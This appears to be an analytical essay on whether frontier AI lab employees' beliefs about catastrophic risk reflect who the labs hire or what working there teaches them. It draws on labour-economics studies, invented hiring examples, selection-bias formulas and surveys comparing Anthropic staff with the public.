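Meta's recruiting campaign in the summer of 2025 inadvertently tested what keeps people at a lab. Mark Zuckerberg approached researchers personally and reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million. People who cared mostly about money had a strong reason to leave, and if they did, those who stayed should have been more committed to their lab's mission on average.

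Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, believed Meta's multi-million-dollar offers were real but said his company had been "much less affected" than many others because its people were mission-oriented. *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic* (Sohail) reports that his colleagues reasoned that the best outcome at Meta was to make money, whereas at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. He didn't blame those who accepted, since people's circumstances differ. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said people were staying anyway.

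They may also have expected to get richer by staying. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by late July the press reported talks at around $170 billion. By May 2026 the company was reportedly discussing a valuation close to $1 trillion. An employee with shares worth $10 million at the March 2025 price would have held about $160 million at $1 trillion, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Nobody could be sure of such a rise in the summer of 2025, but an engineer who thought AI would soon transform the economy had good reason to expect one, and therefore had a financial motive to stay as well as a principled one.

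OpenAI's shares were rising too, yet about 40% of the 44 people on a leaked list of Meta's new division had worked at OpenAI, so rising equity was evidently not enough to keep everyone. This rough comparison gives Mann some support, but OpenAI had more staff for Meta to approach, its shares were rising less steeply than Anthropic's, and nobody has published how many offers Meta made at each company. Meta also hired a few people from Anthropic.

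Financial and altruistic motives are hard to distinguish in effective altruists, because someone who plans to give away most of their shares has an altruistic reason to want them to rise in value. Commitment to a lab's mission also doesn't imply fear of AI. An optimist who expects AI to cure most diseases could also prefer affecting the future of humanity to making money at Meta.

### What keeps people who disagree?

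Resignations that make the news overrepresent worried people. When a researcher gives up a fortune and warns that AI could kill everyone, more than 100 million people may see the post. An engineer who leaves Anthropic because she finds it too gloomy will probably attract little attention. A lab could therefore lose its moderates for years, through the evaporative cooling that Yudkowsky described, without any news coverage. But some worried people may also leave quietly, because those who care most about the danger may find the work the most stressful or feel that managers ignore them.

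Many people who disagree with their lab don't leave. Nolan reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei was apparently among them, so Anthropic employees could sign without defying their leadership, and people could sign without thinking the risk was high. Still, the letter shows that wanting AI to slow down does not by itself drive people out of the labs. For each person who has publicly resigned over safety, many others share at least some of the same concerns and have stayed.

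Money is one reason people stay. Employees usually keep vested shares when they leave but lose the unvested ones, so a lab that grants new shares every year always gives them a reason to wait. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in additional equity, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence. Google DeepMind has reportedly bound some researchers to contracts that bar them from working for a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, with pay. These incentives and restrictions apply to people whatever they believe, so a lab's opinions stay more mixed than they would if everyone who disagreed could leave easily. Some of those who disagree may still go once they have sold their shares.

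Replying to Coxon in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This counts against the simple idea that the labs steadily lose everyone who is afraid, because if fear drove people out quickly, the longest-serving staff should be among the calmest. However, Anthropic's early staff may well have been so worried to begin with that those who remain are still more concerned than later hires. Senior people may also know more about the unreleased models, or may have changed their minds over the years. Marks gave no figures, and seniority is not quite the same as length of service.

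## What do studies of other employers show about views held on arrival and views acquired later?

Outside AI, economists and psychologists have found ways to separate selection from influence. Some have randomly varied job advertisements and compared the people who responded. Others have measured people before and after they joined an organisation and compared them with people who never joined. Most of this research concerns values and personality rather than factual judgements such as risk estimates.

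### Experiments with recruitment messages

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List started a company to study its applicants. They offered data-entry work to about 1,100 job seekers in the United States and told some of them, chosen at random, about the firm's charitable work. The message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. The people it attracted also did more work and did it better. They may not have cared about the cause, however, because they could have inferred that a generous company treats its staff well.

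A good cause can also lead people to accept less pay. *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments on online job marketplaces. In one, people who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less for the same job. In the other, the average effect was marginal, but the best workers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. These were short jobs, so workers gave up far less money than they would by accepting lower pay throughout a career.

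A much larger experiment took place in Zambia in 2010, when the government was recruiting community health assistants, who visit households in remote areas. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, the posters advertised a career that could lead to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. In the other, they read "Want to serve your community?" The requirements were identical. The posters drew 2,457 applications, and the researchers questioned the 1,585 people who came to an interview.

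The career posters attracted people with better exam results (an average of 24.8 points against 23.3), and more of them hoped for a higher-ranked job (25% against 19%). Officials had feared that such applicants would care less about their neighbours. They scored slightly lower on a measure that combined a sense of closeness to the community with a wish to stay there (2.34 against 2.51). But this is only weak evidence that the officials were right, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if the posters made no difference (p = 0.24).

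The people hired in both groups seem to have cared equally about the work. Ashraf and colleagues argue that someone with excellent exam results has better-paid options than visiting remote households, so she will probably apply only if she cares about the work. Local panels hired mainly on ability, so they also got people who cared. Health workers attracted by the career posters made 29% more household visits than the other group, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25% lower.

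This reasoning applies much less well to a frontier lab today, because few of its engineers could earn more elsewhere. It fits Anthropic's first recruits better, because they joined before the company had a product.

Ashraf and colleagues cite an experiment by Erika Deserranno in Uganda, where the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates from applying to a non-profit. In Mexico, by contrast, higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as public-spirited. The effect of high pay may depend on what applicants infer from it. A generous offer from a charity might suggest that the job is about money, but applicants would expect one from an AI company.

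*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) examines which people a company's values attract, using an experiment in Brazil with Catho, a large job-matching site. In late 2022, 1,206 job seekers each rated their interest in 20 invented job postings from 1 to 7. They knew the postings were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Catho would use the ratings to suggest real jobs. Some postings, chosen at random, included a sentence or certificate about the firm's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. On average, this raised interest by only a tenth of a point, about as much as extra pay worth 10% of the mean wage.

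Interest in ESG varied widely between groups and was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. When the researchers combined the ratings with Brazilian employment records, they estimated that a firm's ESG activities were worth about 16% of pay to skilled workers and about 1% to unskilled ones. *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (Rauter, 2025) compares ESG with 17 other benefits and finds that it divided job seekers the most. Pensions, medical benefits and most of the rest appealed about equally to everyone.

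A company that advertises a better pension should therefore attract more applicants of a similar kind, while one that advertises its values should attract a different mix. A lab's warnings about catastrophe probably work more like advertising values. But the Brazilians only rated their interest, and some might have applied for the same jobs regardless. The Brazilian postings and the Zambian posters also described employers or jobs that were new to the reader. Most people who apply to OpenAI or Anthropic have already read a lot about the company, so rewording its advertisements would probably have less effect than a change in its reputation.

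### Why would an employer want believers?

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, built a mathematical model of workers who value an organisation's mission. They had schools, non-profits and public bureaucracies in mind. In a simple version, a worker's effort *e* is the probability that a project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays the worker a bonus *b* when it happens. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ in money. If effort costs the worker 50*e*² dollars' worth of trouble, she does best by choosing

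*e* = (*b* + θ) / 100

A dollar of satisfaction therefore motivates her exactly as much as a dollar of bonus. The employer wants to maximise (π − *b*) × *e*, and does so by setting

*b* = (π − θ) / 2

If the worker values success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero. The table applies these formulas to a project worth $80 to the employer.

| | Worker who shares the mission (θ = $40) | Indifferent worker (θ = $0) |
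|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | $20 | $40 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 40% |
| Average bonus paid | $12 | $16 |
| Employer's average gain | $36 | $16 |

The employer pays the believer less and still gets more work from her. The bonus formula applies only if she has no better offer. If rivals are bidding for her, the employer has to give her as much as she could get elsewhere, but her satisfaction counts towards that. Within limits, the employer can then cut the bonus by a dollar for each extra dollar's worth of satisfaction.

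Competition in this model also matches people with employers who share their mission, even without interviews about values. If a believer works for an employer whose mission she doesn't share, an employer who shares hers can offer her a deal that leaves both her and the new employer better off, so she should eventually move.

The evidence that believers accept lower pay is mixed. Colonnelli and colleagues cite Swedish research that found workers earned substantially less at more environmentally sustainable firms. But according to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, studies comparing pay at non-profits and ordinary firms have had conflicting results. Anthropic pays well, so low pay isn't keeping indifferent applicants away from it. This doesn't refute the model, because the company may be competing for scarcer people.

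Besley and Ghatak also point out that employees hired for their belief in a mission can resist change. People who took a job for one mission have less reason to work hard for another, so a leader who wants to alter the organisation's purpose has to pay them more or replace them. OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024 could be an example, if they left because the company had given products more priority.

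People normally choose their employers, and those who choose a cause may be more diligent anyway, so it is hard to tell whether believing in the cause makes them work harder. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem through random assignment. They asked potential participants about their political preferences, and weeks later randomly assigned participants to work for a candidate they might support or oppose. The labour economics institute IZA, which published an early version of the research, reports that people assigned to the opposing candidate did 43% less work. Performance pay greatly narrowed the gap, mostly because these workers sped up.

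A single experimental task is very different from years in a job, but the result suggests that money can partly replace belief as a reason to work hard. If her pay depends on results, an engineer who thinks her lab's fears are silly may work as hard as a colleague who shares them. Managers and outside observers would then learn little about her beliefs by watching her work.

### People measured before and after they entered

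Economists have a reputation for being more selfish than other people, and many economists blame their education. Frey and Meier (2003) tested both ideas in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, using records of about 28,000 students at the University of Zurich over five semesters. Students there decide each semester whether to give money to two social funds. Students of business economics gave the least, which Frey and Meier attribute to the kind of people who chose the subject. Students of political economics, which most universities call economics, did not give less as they advanced through the course.

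In this case, essentially all of the difference was present on arrival, and none seems to have come from the teaching. Some of the stability might be habit, since a student who refuses in her first semester may refuse again without thinking. Lectures are also a weaker influence than a job, which fills most of the week and provides an income and many of a person's friends.

German conscription allowed a better test of how an organisation changes its members, because young men could choose civilian service instead of the army. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Joshua Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) used personality measurements taken in high school, before the men did either. The future soldiers were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience than the others. After training, they were also less agreeable than a comparison group, and the difference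 remained five years later.

Agreeableness therefore shows both selection and influence, working in the same direction. The army attracted less agreeable men and then seems to have left them less agreeable than they would otherwise have been. The later effect was small, at most about a third of a standard deviation judging by the figures in The Psychologist. Other traits changed alike in soldiers and civilians. Without the civilian comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to the army. They concluded instead that the maturity people often credit to military training may come from that time of life.

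A researcher who followed only lab staff could similarly credit the lab with a change in views that came from the news. She would also need to follow similar people in other jobs, ideally including some who had turned down an offer from the same lab.

Even a well-designed study of this kind can lose most of its participants. Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn compared Swiss recruits with civilians four times over 54 weeks, starting with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians. The number taking part in each assessment ranged from 1,632 down to 288. Such losses could be especially misleading in a study of lab staff, because people who resign over their beliefs may stop answering the survey when they leave.

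### Do organisations become more uniform?

Researchers have also tested Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model directly, with mixed results. The most favourable large test is his own study, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which covered about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. The organisation a manager worked for accounted for 24% of the variation in personality scores. That is a lot for something as broad as personality, although about three-quarters of the variation was between people with the same employer.

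A comparison at one moment can't show whether selection or influence made the managers alike. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* criticises earlier tests for this reason, because they compared organisations with each other but didn't check whether each one became more uniform over time.

Later evidence from Europe was less favourable to Schneider. *Testing the homogeneity hypothesis of personality* (2021) reports that agreement between managers' personality profiles was only 10–39% within organisations, compared with 56–68% within countries. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 workers in eight organisations and eight occupations for *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*. They found that workers resembled both their colleagues and others in the same occupation in personality. This fits Billsberry's study of British job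 applicants.

A difference in views between Anthropic's staff and the American public could likewise reflect the views of machine learning engineers or of people in San Francisco. Comparing the staff with engineers of similar age who work nearby on something else would remove much of this ambiguity.

Tests of the separate stages have produced weaker results than comparisons of whole organisations. In *Do People Make the Place?*, researchers gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. The people who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but the two groups were similar in the other needs measured.

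Schaubroeck and colleagues studied 681 people in five organisations for *Organization and occupation influences in the attraction-selection-attrition process* (1998). They found that the relationship between personality and the intention to quit depended on the organisation and the occupation. This is consistent with the idea that each workplace loses a different kind of person, though many people who intend to quit never do. In *Reframing turnover/personality research in the context of the attraction-selection-attrition hypothesis* (1990), Bretz and Dreher found no significant links between personality and uniformity, and suggested that researchers work out what "fit" consists of before looking for its effects.

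Weak sorting on personality doesn't rule out strong sorting on beliefs about AI. Job seekers can easily find out what a lab's leaders have said about catastrophe, but they can't look up the average neuroticism of a company's staff. Applicants who care about catastrophic risk therefore have much better information to sort on than the people in most tests of Schneider's model.

### Beliefs that evidence can change

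The Zambian experiment also measured recruits' beliefs about a matter of fact, which few studies do. When the new health workers arrived for training, Ashraf and colleagues gave each one 50 beans to divide among cards that described possible benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career posters put 38% more weight on career opportunities than those who had seen the community posters. They all then trained together for a year and heard the same information about promotion. When the researchers repeated the exercise 22 months after the first, the difference had disappeared.

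The workers who had seen the community posters now gave 27% more weight to career opportunities and 15% less to serving the community. Those who had seen the career posters already knew about promotion, and their answers didn't change. Dropouts can't explain much of the convergence, because only 4% of the community-poster group left during training. The answers reflected what people valued as well as what they expected, but the pattern fits with recruits mostly learning facts.

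A difference in belief that was clear on arrival vanished within two years, while the Zurich students' difference in generosity lasted as long as Frey and Meier followed it. Risk estimates may also be less stable than generosity. If a lab hires someone because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, she could change that estimate as soon as she sees evidence that outsiders lack, but the evidence probably wouldn't change her willingness to give money away.

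But a lab can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe the way Zambia's health ministry could settle the question of promotion. New staff can learn how capable the unreleased models are and how often safety measures fail, but they can't observe whether a future system will kill everyone, and colleagues who have seen the same test results still disagree about that. Shared evidence should therefore narrow disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive more than disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Differences in the views about danger that staff held before joining could last for years, especially if they come from general optimism or distrust of institutions, which are closer to the traits that psychologists measured in the soldiers.

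Convergence at a lab would also be harder to interpret than in Zambia, where the researchers knew who had missed the information about careers, and those were the people whose views changed. A new engineer whose risk estimate drifts towards that of her longer-serving colleagues may have learned what they know, or she may find it uncomfortable to disagree with them. To tell which, a researcher could compare teams when a lab gives some of them a new model's test results before others. If evidence is changing people's views, the teams that see the results first should change theirs first, whatever their colleagues already believe.

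## How large a gap can selection produce if nobody changes their mind?

Selection can produce a gap of almost any size, because a lab needs only a few hundred people and could in principle hire them all from one end of a field's range of opinion. In practice, the size depends on how strongly a person's chance of joining varies with their risk estimate. No lab has published figures on this, but a hypothetical example shows how modest differences in hiring can produce a sizable gap.

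### An invented example

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 researchers with the skills to work at a frontier lab, 6,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 3,000 at 10% and 1,000 at 50%, for an average of 8.6%. Two labs recruit from this pool, one pitching itself mainly on safety and the other on speed. Nobody ever changes their estimate.

| Risk estimate | Researchers | Hired by the safety-pitched lab | Hired by the speed-pitched lab |
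|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 240 (4%) |
| 10% | 3,000 | 180 (6%) | 60 (2%) |
| 50% | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 300 |
| Average estimate | 8.6% | 13.8% | 2.8% |

Each percentage in brackets combines the share of researchers who apply with the share of applicants the lab hires. A rate of 6% could mean that 12% apply and half of them get in, or that 60% apply and a tenth of them get in. The safety-pitched lab hires a smaller share of the most worried researchers than of the moderately worried because some of the most worried refuse on principle to work there.

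The first lab's average is almost five times the second's, although neither needed to ask anyone for a risk estimate. The 9,420 researchers who joined neither lab still average 8.6%. This fits AI Impacts' argument that selection mostly distorts the small group selected.

The first lab's average depends heavily on its 40 most worried employees. Without them, it would be 7.8%, below the field's average. If the lab had hired 6% of the most worried researchers, its average would be 16.2%. The lab's median would be 10% in each of these cases, compared with 1% for the field. A survey that reported medians would therefore show a large gap even where the averages were nearly equal.

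Suppose that each year the first lab loses 10% of its staff in the two less worried groups and 30% of those who put the risk at 50%. The 10% rate is realistic, since it would leave 81% of people after two years, and *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) gives 80% for Anthropic's early hires. After two years, 214 of the lab's 280 people remain, and their average risk estimate has fallen from 13.8% to 11.6%. Someone who compared the two averages could easily conclude that working at the lab had reassured people.

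Exit interviews might not reveal what had happened. Only about 20 of the 66 people who left put the risk at 50%, so a manager who interviewed them all would hear mostly lower estimates and might reasonably think that fear of catastrophe had little to do with turnover.

### The same average from changed minds

A third lab hires at random from the same pool, so its recruits average 8.6%. After they join, something they see at work raises everyone's estimate by 60%, so 1% becomes 1.6%, 10% becomes 16%, and 50% becomes 80%. The new average is 13.8%, the same as at the safety-pitched lab before anyone left. A survey that reported only averages would give the same result for both labs, even though selection explains the whole gap at the safety-pitched lab and none of it at this one.

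Publishing every individual answer would distinguish these two labs, because nobody at the first lab says 1.6% or 80%. But influence can also reproduce the first lab's answers exactly. If the third lab hired 280 people at random, it would start with 168 people at 1%, 84 at 10% and 28 at 50%. If 108 people then moved from 1% to 10% and 12 moved from 10% to 50%, the three groups would have 60, 180 and 40 people, the same as at the first lab, where nobody changed their mind.

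Nobody can tell these histories apart from a single survey of current beliefs, however many people answer it. They would also need to know what staff believed when they joined, and even that would not fully settle the question, for the reasons Shalizi and Thomas gave.

The observed gap in risk estimates may be smaller than the gap selection produced, because a lab could reassure its staff. If the safety-pitched lab's 280 recruits all lowered their estimates by a fifth, their average would be 11.0%. A surveyor would then find a gap of 2.4 points with the field, although selection had produced one of 5.2 points. The observed gap is a safer upper limit on selection for forecasts of human-level AI. AI Impacts saw several possible causes that would all make insiders more optimistic in those forecasts and few that would do the opposite, so it judged that selection was probably no larger than the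 whole gap.

### The selection formula

The example uses three groups with hiring rates chosen by hand. Economists have a more general formula for cases where selecting people on one trait shifts the average of another. Greene's *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the example of an income survey that includes only people with a net worth of at least $500,000. Some of them may have low incomes, but wealthy people tend to earn more, so the survey will probably overstate the typical income. If a lab hires people for their interest in its mission, a survey of its staff could overstate the typical risk estimate in the same way.

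The approach is best known from Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), which applied it to women's labour supply. Economists can observe hours of work only for women who have jobs, and the wages these women could earn are likely to differ from what women without jobs could earn. Heckman treated the effect of selection as a missing variable that economists can estimate and add to their equation.

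For a lab, imagine that every researcher has a score for her propensity to join. The score combines everything that makes her likely to end up there, including her interest in the work, her skills, her friends, where she lives and how much the lab wants her. Everyone whose score is above some cut-off joins. If beliefs and scores together follow a two-dimensional bell curve (a joint normal distribution), then

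mean belief of joiners = μ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(*z*) / *p*

The symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the mean belief in the whole pool, including those who join.
- σ is the standard deviation of belief in the pool, a measure of how much people disagree.
- ρ is the correlation between belief and the propensity to join. It runs from −1 to 1, and is zero if the two are unrelated.
- *p* is the share of the pool that joins.
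- *z* is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average propensity.
- φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, which equals e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π).
- λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is how far the joiners' average propensity lies above the pool's, in standard deviations.

Selection shifts joiners' average belief by ρσλ. On average, joiners are λ standard deviations above the mean in their propensity to join, and the correlation ρ determines how much of that difference carries over to their beliefs.

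Suppose ρ is 0.3 and 5% of the pool joins. A bell curve has 5% of its area above *z* = 1.645, where its height is 0.103. Dividing 0.103 by 0.05 gives a λ of 2.06, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives a shift of 0.62 standard deviations.

A bell curve suits risk estimates better in log-odds than in percentages, because percentages can't fall below zero and most people's estimates may be bunched near the bottom of the scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of about −2.94. If the typical researcher says 5% and σ is 1.5 in log-odds, about two-thirds of researchers would give estimates between roughly 1% and 19%.

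A shift of 0.62 standard deviations is 0.62 × 1.5 = 0.93 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The typical (median) joiner's odds are therefore about 2.5 to 19, or 12%, compared with 5% in the pool. The averages are higher, at about 10% in the pool and 18% among joiners, because a few people give very high estimates. The same selection can thus produce a 7-point gap between medians and an 8-point gap between averages.

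### Why weak sorting matters when few people join

With a correlation of 0.3, belief would account for only 9% of the variation in people's propensity to join (0.3² = 0.09). The typical estimate still more than doubles, because the 5% who join are on average two standard deviations above the mean in propensity. Selection that strong noticeably shifts even a trait that is weakly correlated with propensity.

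The table shows the typical estimate among joiners under the same assumptions, for different values of *p* and ρ. The typical estimate in the whole pool is always 5%.

| Share of the pool that joins | λ | Joiners' estimate if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 7% | 15% | 28% |

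Hiring a smaller share of the pool increases the shift, but with diminishing effect. When ρ is 0.3, reducing the share hired from 50% to 5% adds about 5 points to the typical estimate, and reducing it from 5% to 1% adds about 3 more. A very weak correlation has little effect anywhere in this range. If belief alone decided who joined (ρ = 1), the typical estimate among the top 5% would be 50%.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a related equation that doesn't need a bell curve. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, give it as

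sample mean − population mean = *r* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the population size, *n* is the sample size and *r* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether she is in the sample. Unlike ρ, *r* is based on whether people actually joined, not on their underlying propensity to join. If ρ is 0.3 and 5% of people join, *r* is only about 0.14.

For the safety-pitched lab in the invented example, *N* is 10,000 and *n* is 280, so the square root is 5.9. The standard deviation of the estimates is 14.4 percentage points and the gap is 5.2 points, so *r* must be 0.06. The staff's average risk estimate is 60% higher than the field's, yet a person's estimate is almost useless for predicting whether she works at the lab, because very few researchers join it, worried or not.

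Bradley and colleagues used the equation to explain why a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. They calculated that such a survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A more carefully recruited survey of about 1,000 people matched the official figures well. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) cites Meng's warning that more data can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

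The same is true of a lab. If all 280 people at the safety-pitched lab answered a survey, the result would be exactly right about them, but it would estimate the field's average about as accurately as a survey of eight researchers chosen at random. Lab staff may know things that other researchers don't, which is a reason to ask them, but surveying a large number of them adds little to the accuracy of that estimate.

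### How later cohorts can imitate a change of mind

Without a record of what staff used to believe, it may be a mistake to conclude that working at a lab makes people worry just because long-serving employees are more worried than new ones. Economists made a similar inference about immigrants' pay, and it turned out to be unreliable.

*A Nation of Immigrants* (Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, 2014) illustrates the mistake with an imaginary researcher who has only the 1920 US census. US-born workers earn $100 on average, an immigrant who came in 1895 also earns $100, and one who came in 1915 earns $50. The researcher could infer that immigrants start far behind and catch up within 25 years. But the first immigrant might be a literate German craftsman and the second an unskilled Italian labourer, and their pay might have differed just as much when each arrived.

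The researcher could follow the 1895 arrivals from one census to the next, but departures would bias her results. More than a quarter of migrants in that era went back to Europe, and they tended to have worse jobs, so their leaving raised their cohort's average even if nobody had been promoted. To avoid both problems, Abramitzky and colleagues used names, ages and birthplaces to find the same men in the censuses of 1900, 1910 and 1920. The average immigrant who stayed had started in work that paid about as well as native-born men's work, and then advanced at the same rate. Most of the apparent catching up had come from differences between cohorts and from who went home.

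Now suppose that after two years the safety-pitched lab, with 214 people left, hires 856 more whose average estimate is 8.6%, the same as the field's. Its staff grows fivefold to 1,070, and their average estimate falls to 9.2%. Nobody has changed their mind, but a surveyor who compared the lab's average with the 13.8% of two years earlier would wrongly conclude that the staff had become much less worried. Another surveyor who compared people by length of service would find 11.6% among the veterans and 8.6% among the newcomers, and would wrongly conclude that working there makes people more worried.

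The second surveyor's gap of 3 points combines two opposite effects. On joining, the original recruits were 5.2 points more worried than the newcomers, but their average fell by 2.2 points when the most worried of them left. If the least worried had left instead, both effects would have widened the gap. This could produce the pattern Samuel Marks described at Anthropic, where senior employees are more concerned.

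The distortions are not always large. Akee, Chin and Crown (2026), in *Immigrant Earnings Assimilation, 1981–2021*, used US social security records to follow people who arrived between 1981 and 2010. Later cohorts of men started on higher relative pay, so comparing men by length of stay made progress look slower than it was. People who left the country earned less than those who stayed, which made progress look faster. These errors worked in opposite directions, and following individuals gave nearly the same answer as treating the data as separate snapshots. Akee and colleagues suggest this may be partly because those who left were a fairly small share of each cohort.

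At frontier labs, both the share who joined and the correlation between joining and belief could differ from one cohort to the next, because their staffs change so quickly. Anthropic grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and former employees told Axios that its interviews also changed over the years.

For the same reason, a surveyor who looks only at the trend can't assume that the error from selection is the same every year and cancels out. Bradley and colleagues tested a similar assumption for the vaccine surveys and found that it was false. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by a few percentage points in January 2021 and 17 by mid-May, so it exaggerated the rise as well as the level.

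The surveyor can avoid this error by comparing each answer with the same person's earlier answer. At the invented lab, the 214 people who stayed would answer the same way both times, and she would correctly find no change. She would have to leave out the first answers of the 66 who left, or she would again find a fall of 2.2 points.

### Which assumptions matter

The formula assumes that the typical belief rises or falls steadily with the propensity to join. The invented lab doesn't fit this assumption, because moderately worried researchers are the most likely to join and the most worried are somewhat less likely. A single correlation describes this pattern badly. If enough of the most worried refused to join, ρ could be close to zero, and the formula would predict almost no shift in the mean. That prediction might be right, but the formula would miss a large reduction in the range of opinion.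 Meng's equation would still hold, but *r* usually can't be calculated until the gap is known, so the equation can't predict the gap.

In the standard case, selection hardly narrows the spread of opinion. When ρ is 0.3 and 5% join, Greene's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 1.44 in log-odds among joiners, compared with 1.5 in the pool. If influence had raised everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the standard deviation would have stayed at 1.5. In principle this difference could help distinguish selection from influence, but a survey would need answers from more than a thousand staff to detect it reliably, even if the pool's standard deviation were known exactly.

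The gap also depends on the choice of pool. A lab might employ 5% of the people who could do its research but far less than 1% of all software engineers, and those two groups could have different typical beliefs to begin with.

The formula also uses people's beliefs at the time they joined, without explaining how they formed them. If a lab's essays about catastrophe changed someone's mind over the two years before she applied, she would still count as selected. ρ can also be positive when beliefs don't affect who joins. For example, friends in the AI safety community might both raise a researcher's risk estimate and get her an interview, even if neither she nor the lab considered that estimate.

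Solving the formula for ρ shows how much sorting a given gap would require. Suppose the typical outsider puts the risk at 5% and the typical employee puts it at 15%, with σ still at 1.5. If the lab employs 5% of the pool, selection could explain the whole gap with a ρ of about 0.39. If it employs 1%, a ρ of 0.30 would be enough. Measuring the actual ρ would require risk estimates from people who never joined and from recruits before their first day.

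## How far apart are insiders and outsiders in measured beliefs?

Lab staff expect far more from AI than the public does, but it is much less clear whether they also think a catastrophe is more likely. Nobody seems to have published answers to the same question about catastrophe from both a frontier lab's staff and a group of outsiders. Researchers have instead studied related beliefs, or similar groups such as AI engineers at ordinary companies. Insiders look more worried than outsiders in some of these comparisons and less worried in others.

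### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. It asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, whether or not anyone used it that way. The easiest task was writing everyday emails, and the hardest was making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

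The two groups disagreed just as much about their own jobs. On average, the staff thought AI would be able to handle 75% of their working time by 2030, while employed Americans said 28%. Some of this difference may come from the jobs themselves, since a programmer's work suits today's models better than a plumber's does. The question about scientific discovery avoids this problem because everyone was judging the same task.

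Anthropic doesn't seem to have asked either group about catastrophe. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, lists the study's five topics as what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. The 52-point gap is therefore a gap in expected capability, and an employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 could either fear it or welcome it.

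Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. According to Park, Sacher and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. If they also reasoned alike about catastrophe, the staff would be more worried than the public simply because the staff expect more capable AI. But unemployment follows fairly directly from AI doing people's work, whereas extinction requires many further steps, on which the groups might disagree.

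The 39% figure is approximate. It comes from an online panel that people choose to join, and Anthropic asked only about half of the respondents about 2030 and the rest about 2027. Respondents from the public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Counting them as people who did not expect a discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the figure rose to 44%. None of these differences is nearly large enough to close the gap with the staff.

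In a late 2025 survey, Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears. It does not appear to have published how its own employees would answer the same questions, which would be useful to know.

### Lab researchers and academics

The interviews by Field and colleagues are the best evidence on how lab researchers compare with academics, but the sample is small. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They included seven current lab employees, nine academics, and four people who had left a lab. In groups this small, a different answer from one person would change the group's percentage by 11 to 25 points.

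Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so concern was common outside the labs as well. Current lab staff and academics disagreed mainly about whether such automation was close and could become explosive. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path to it was. Their views might mean that doubters are more likely to leave, or that people become more doubtful after leaving, but four people are too few to tell which.

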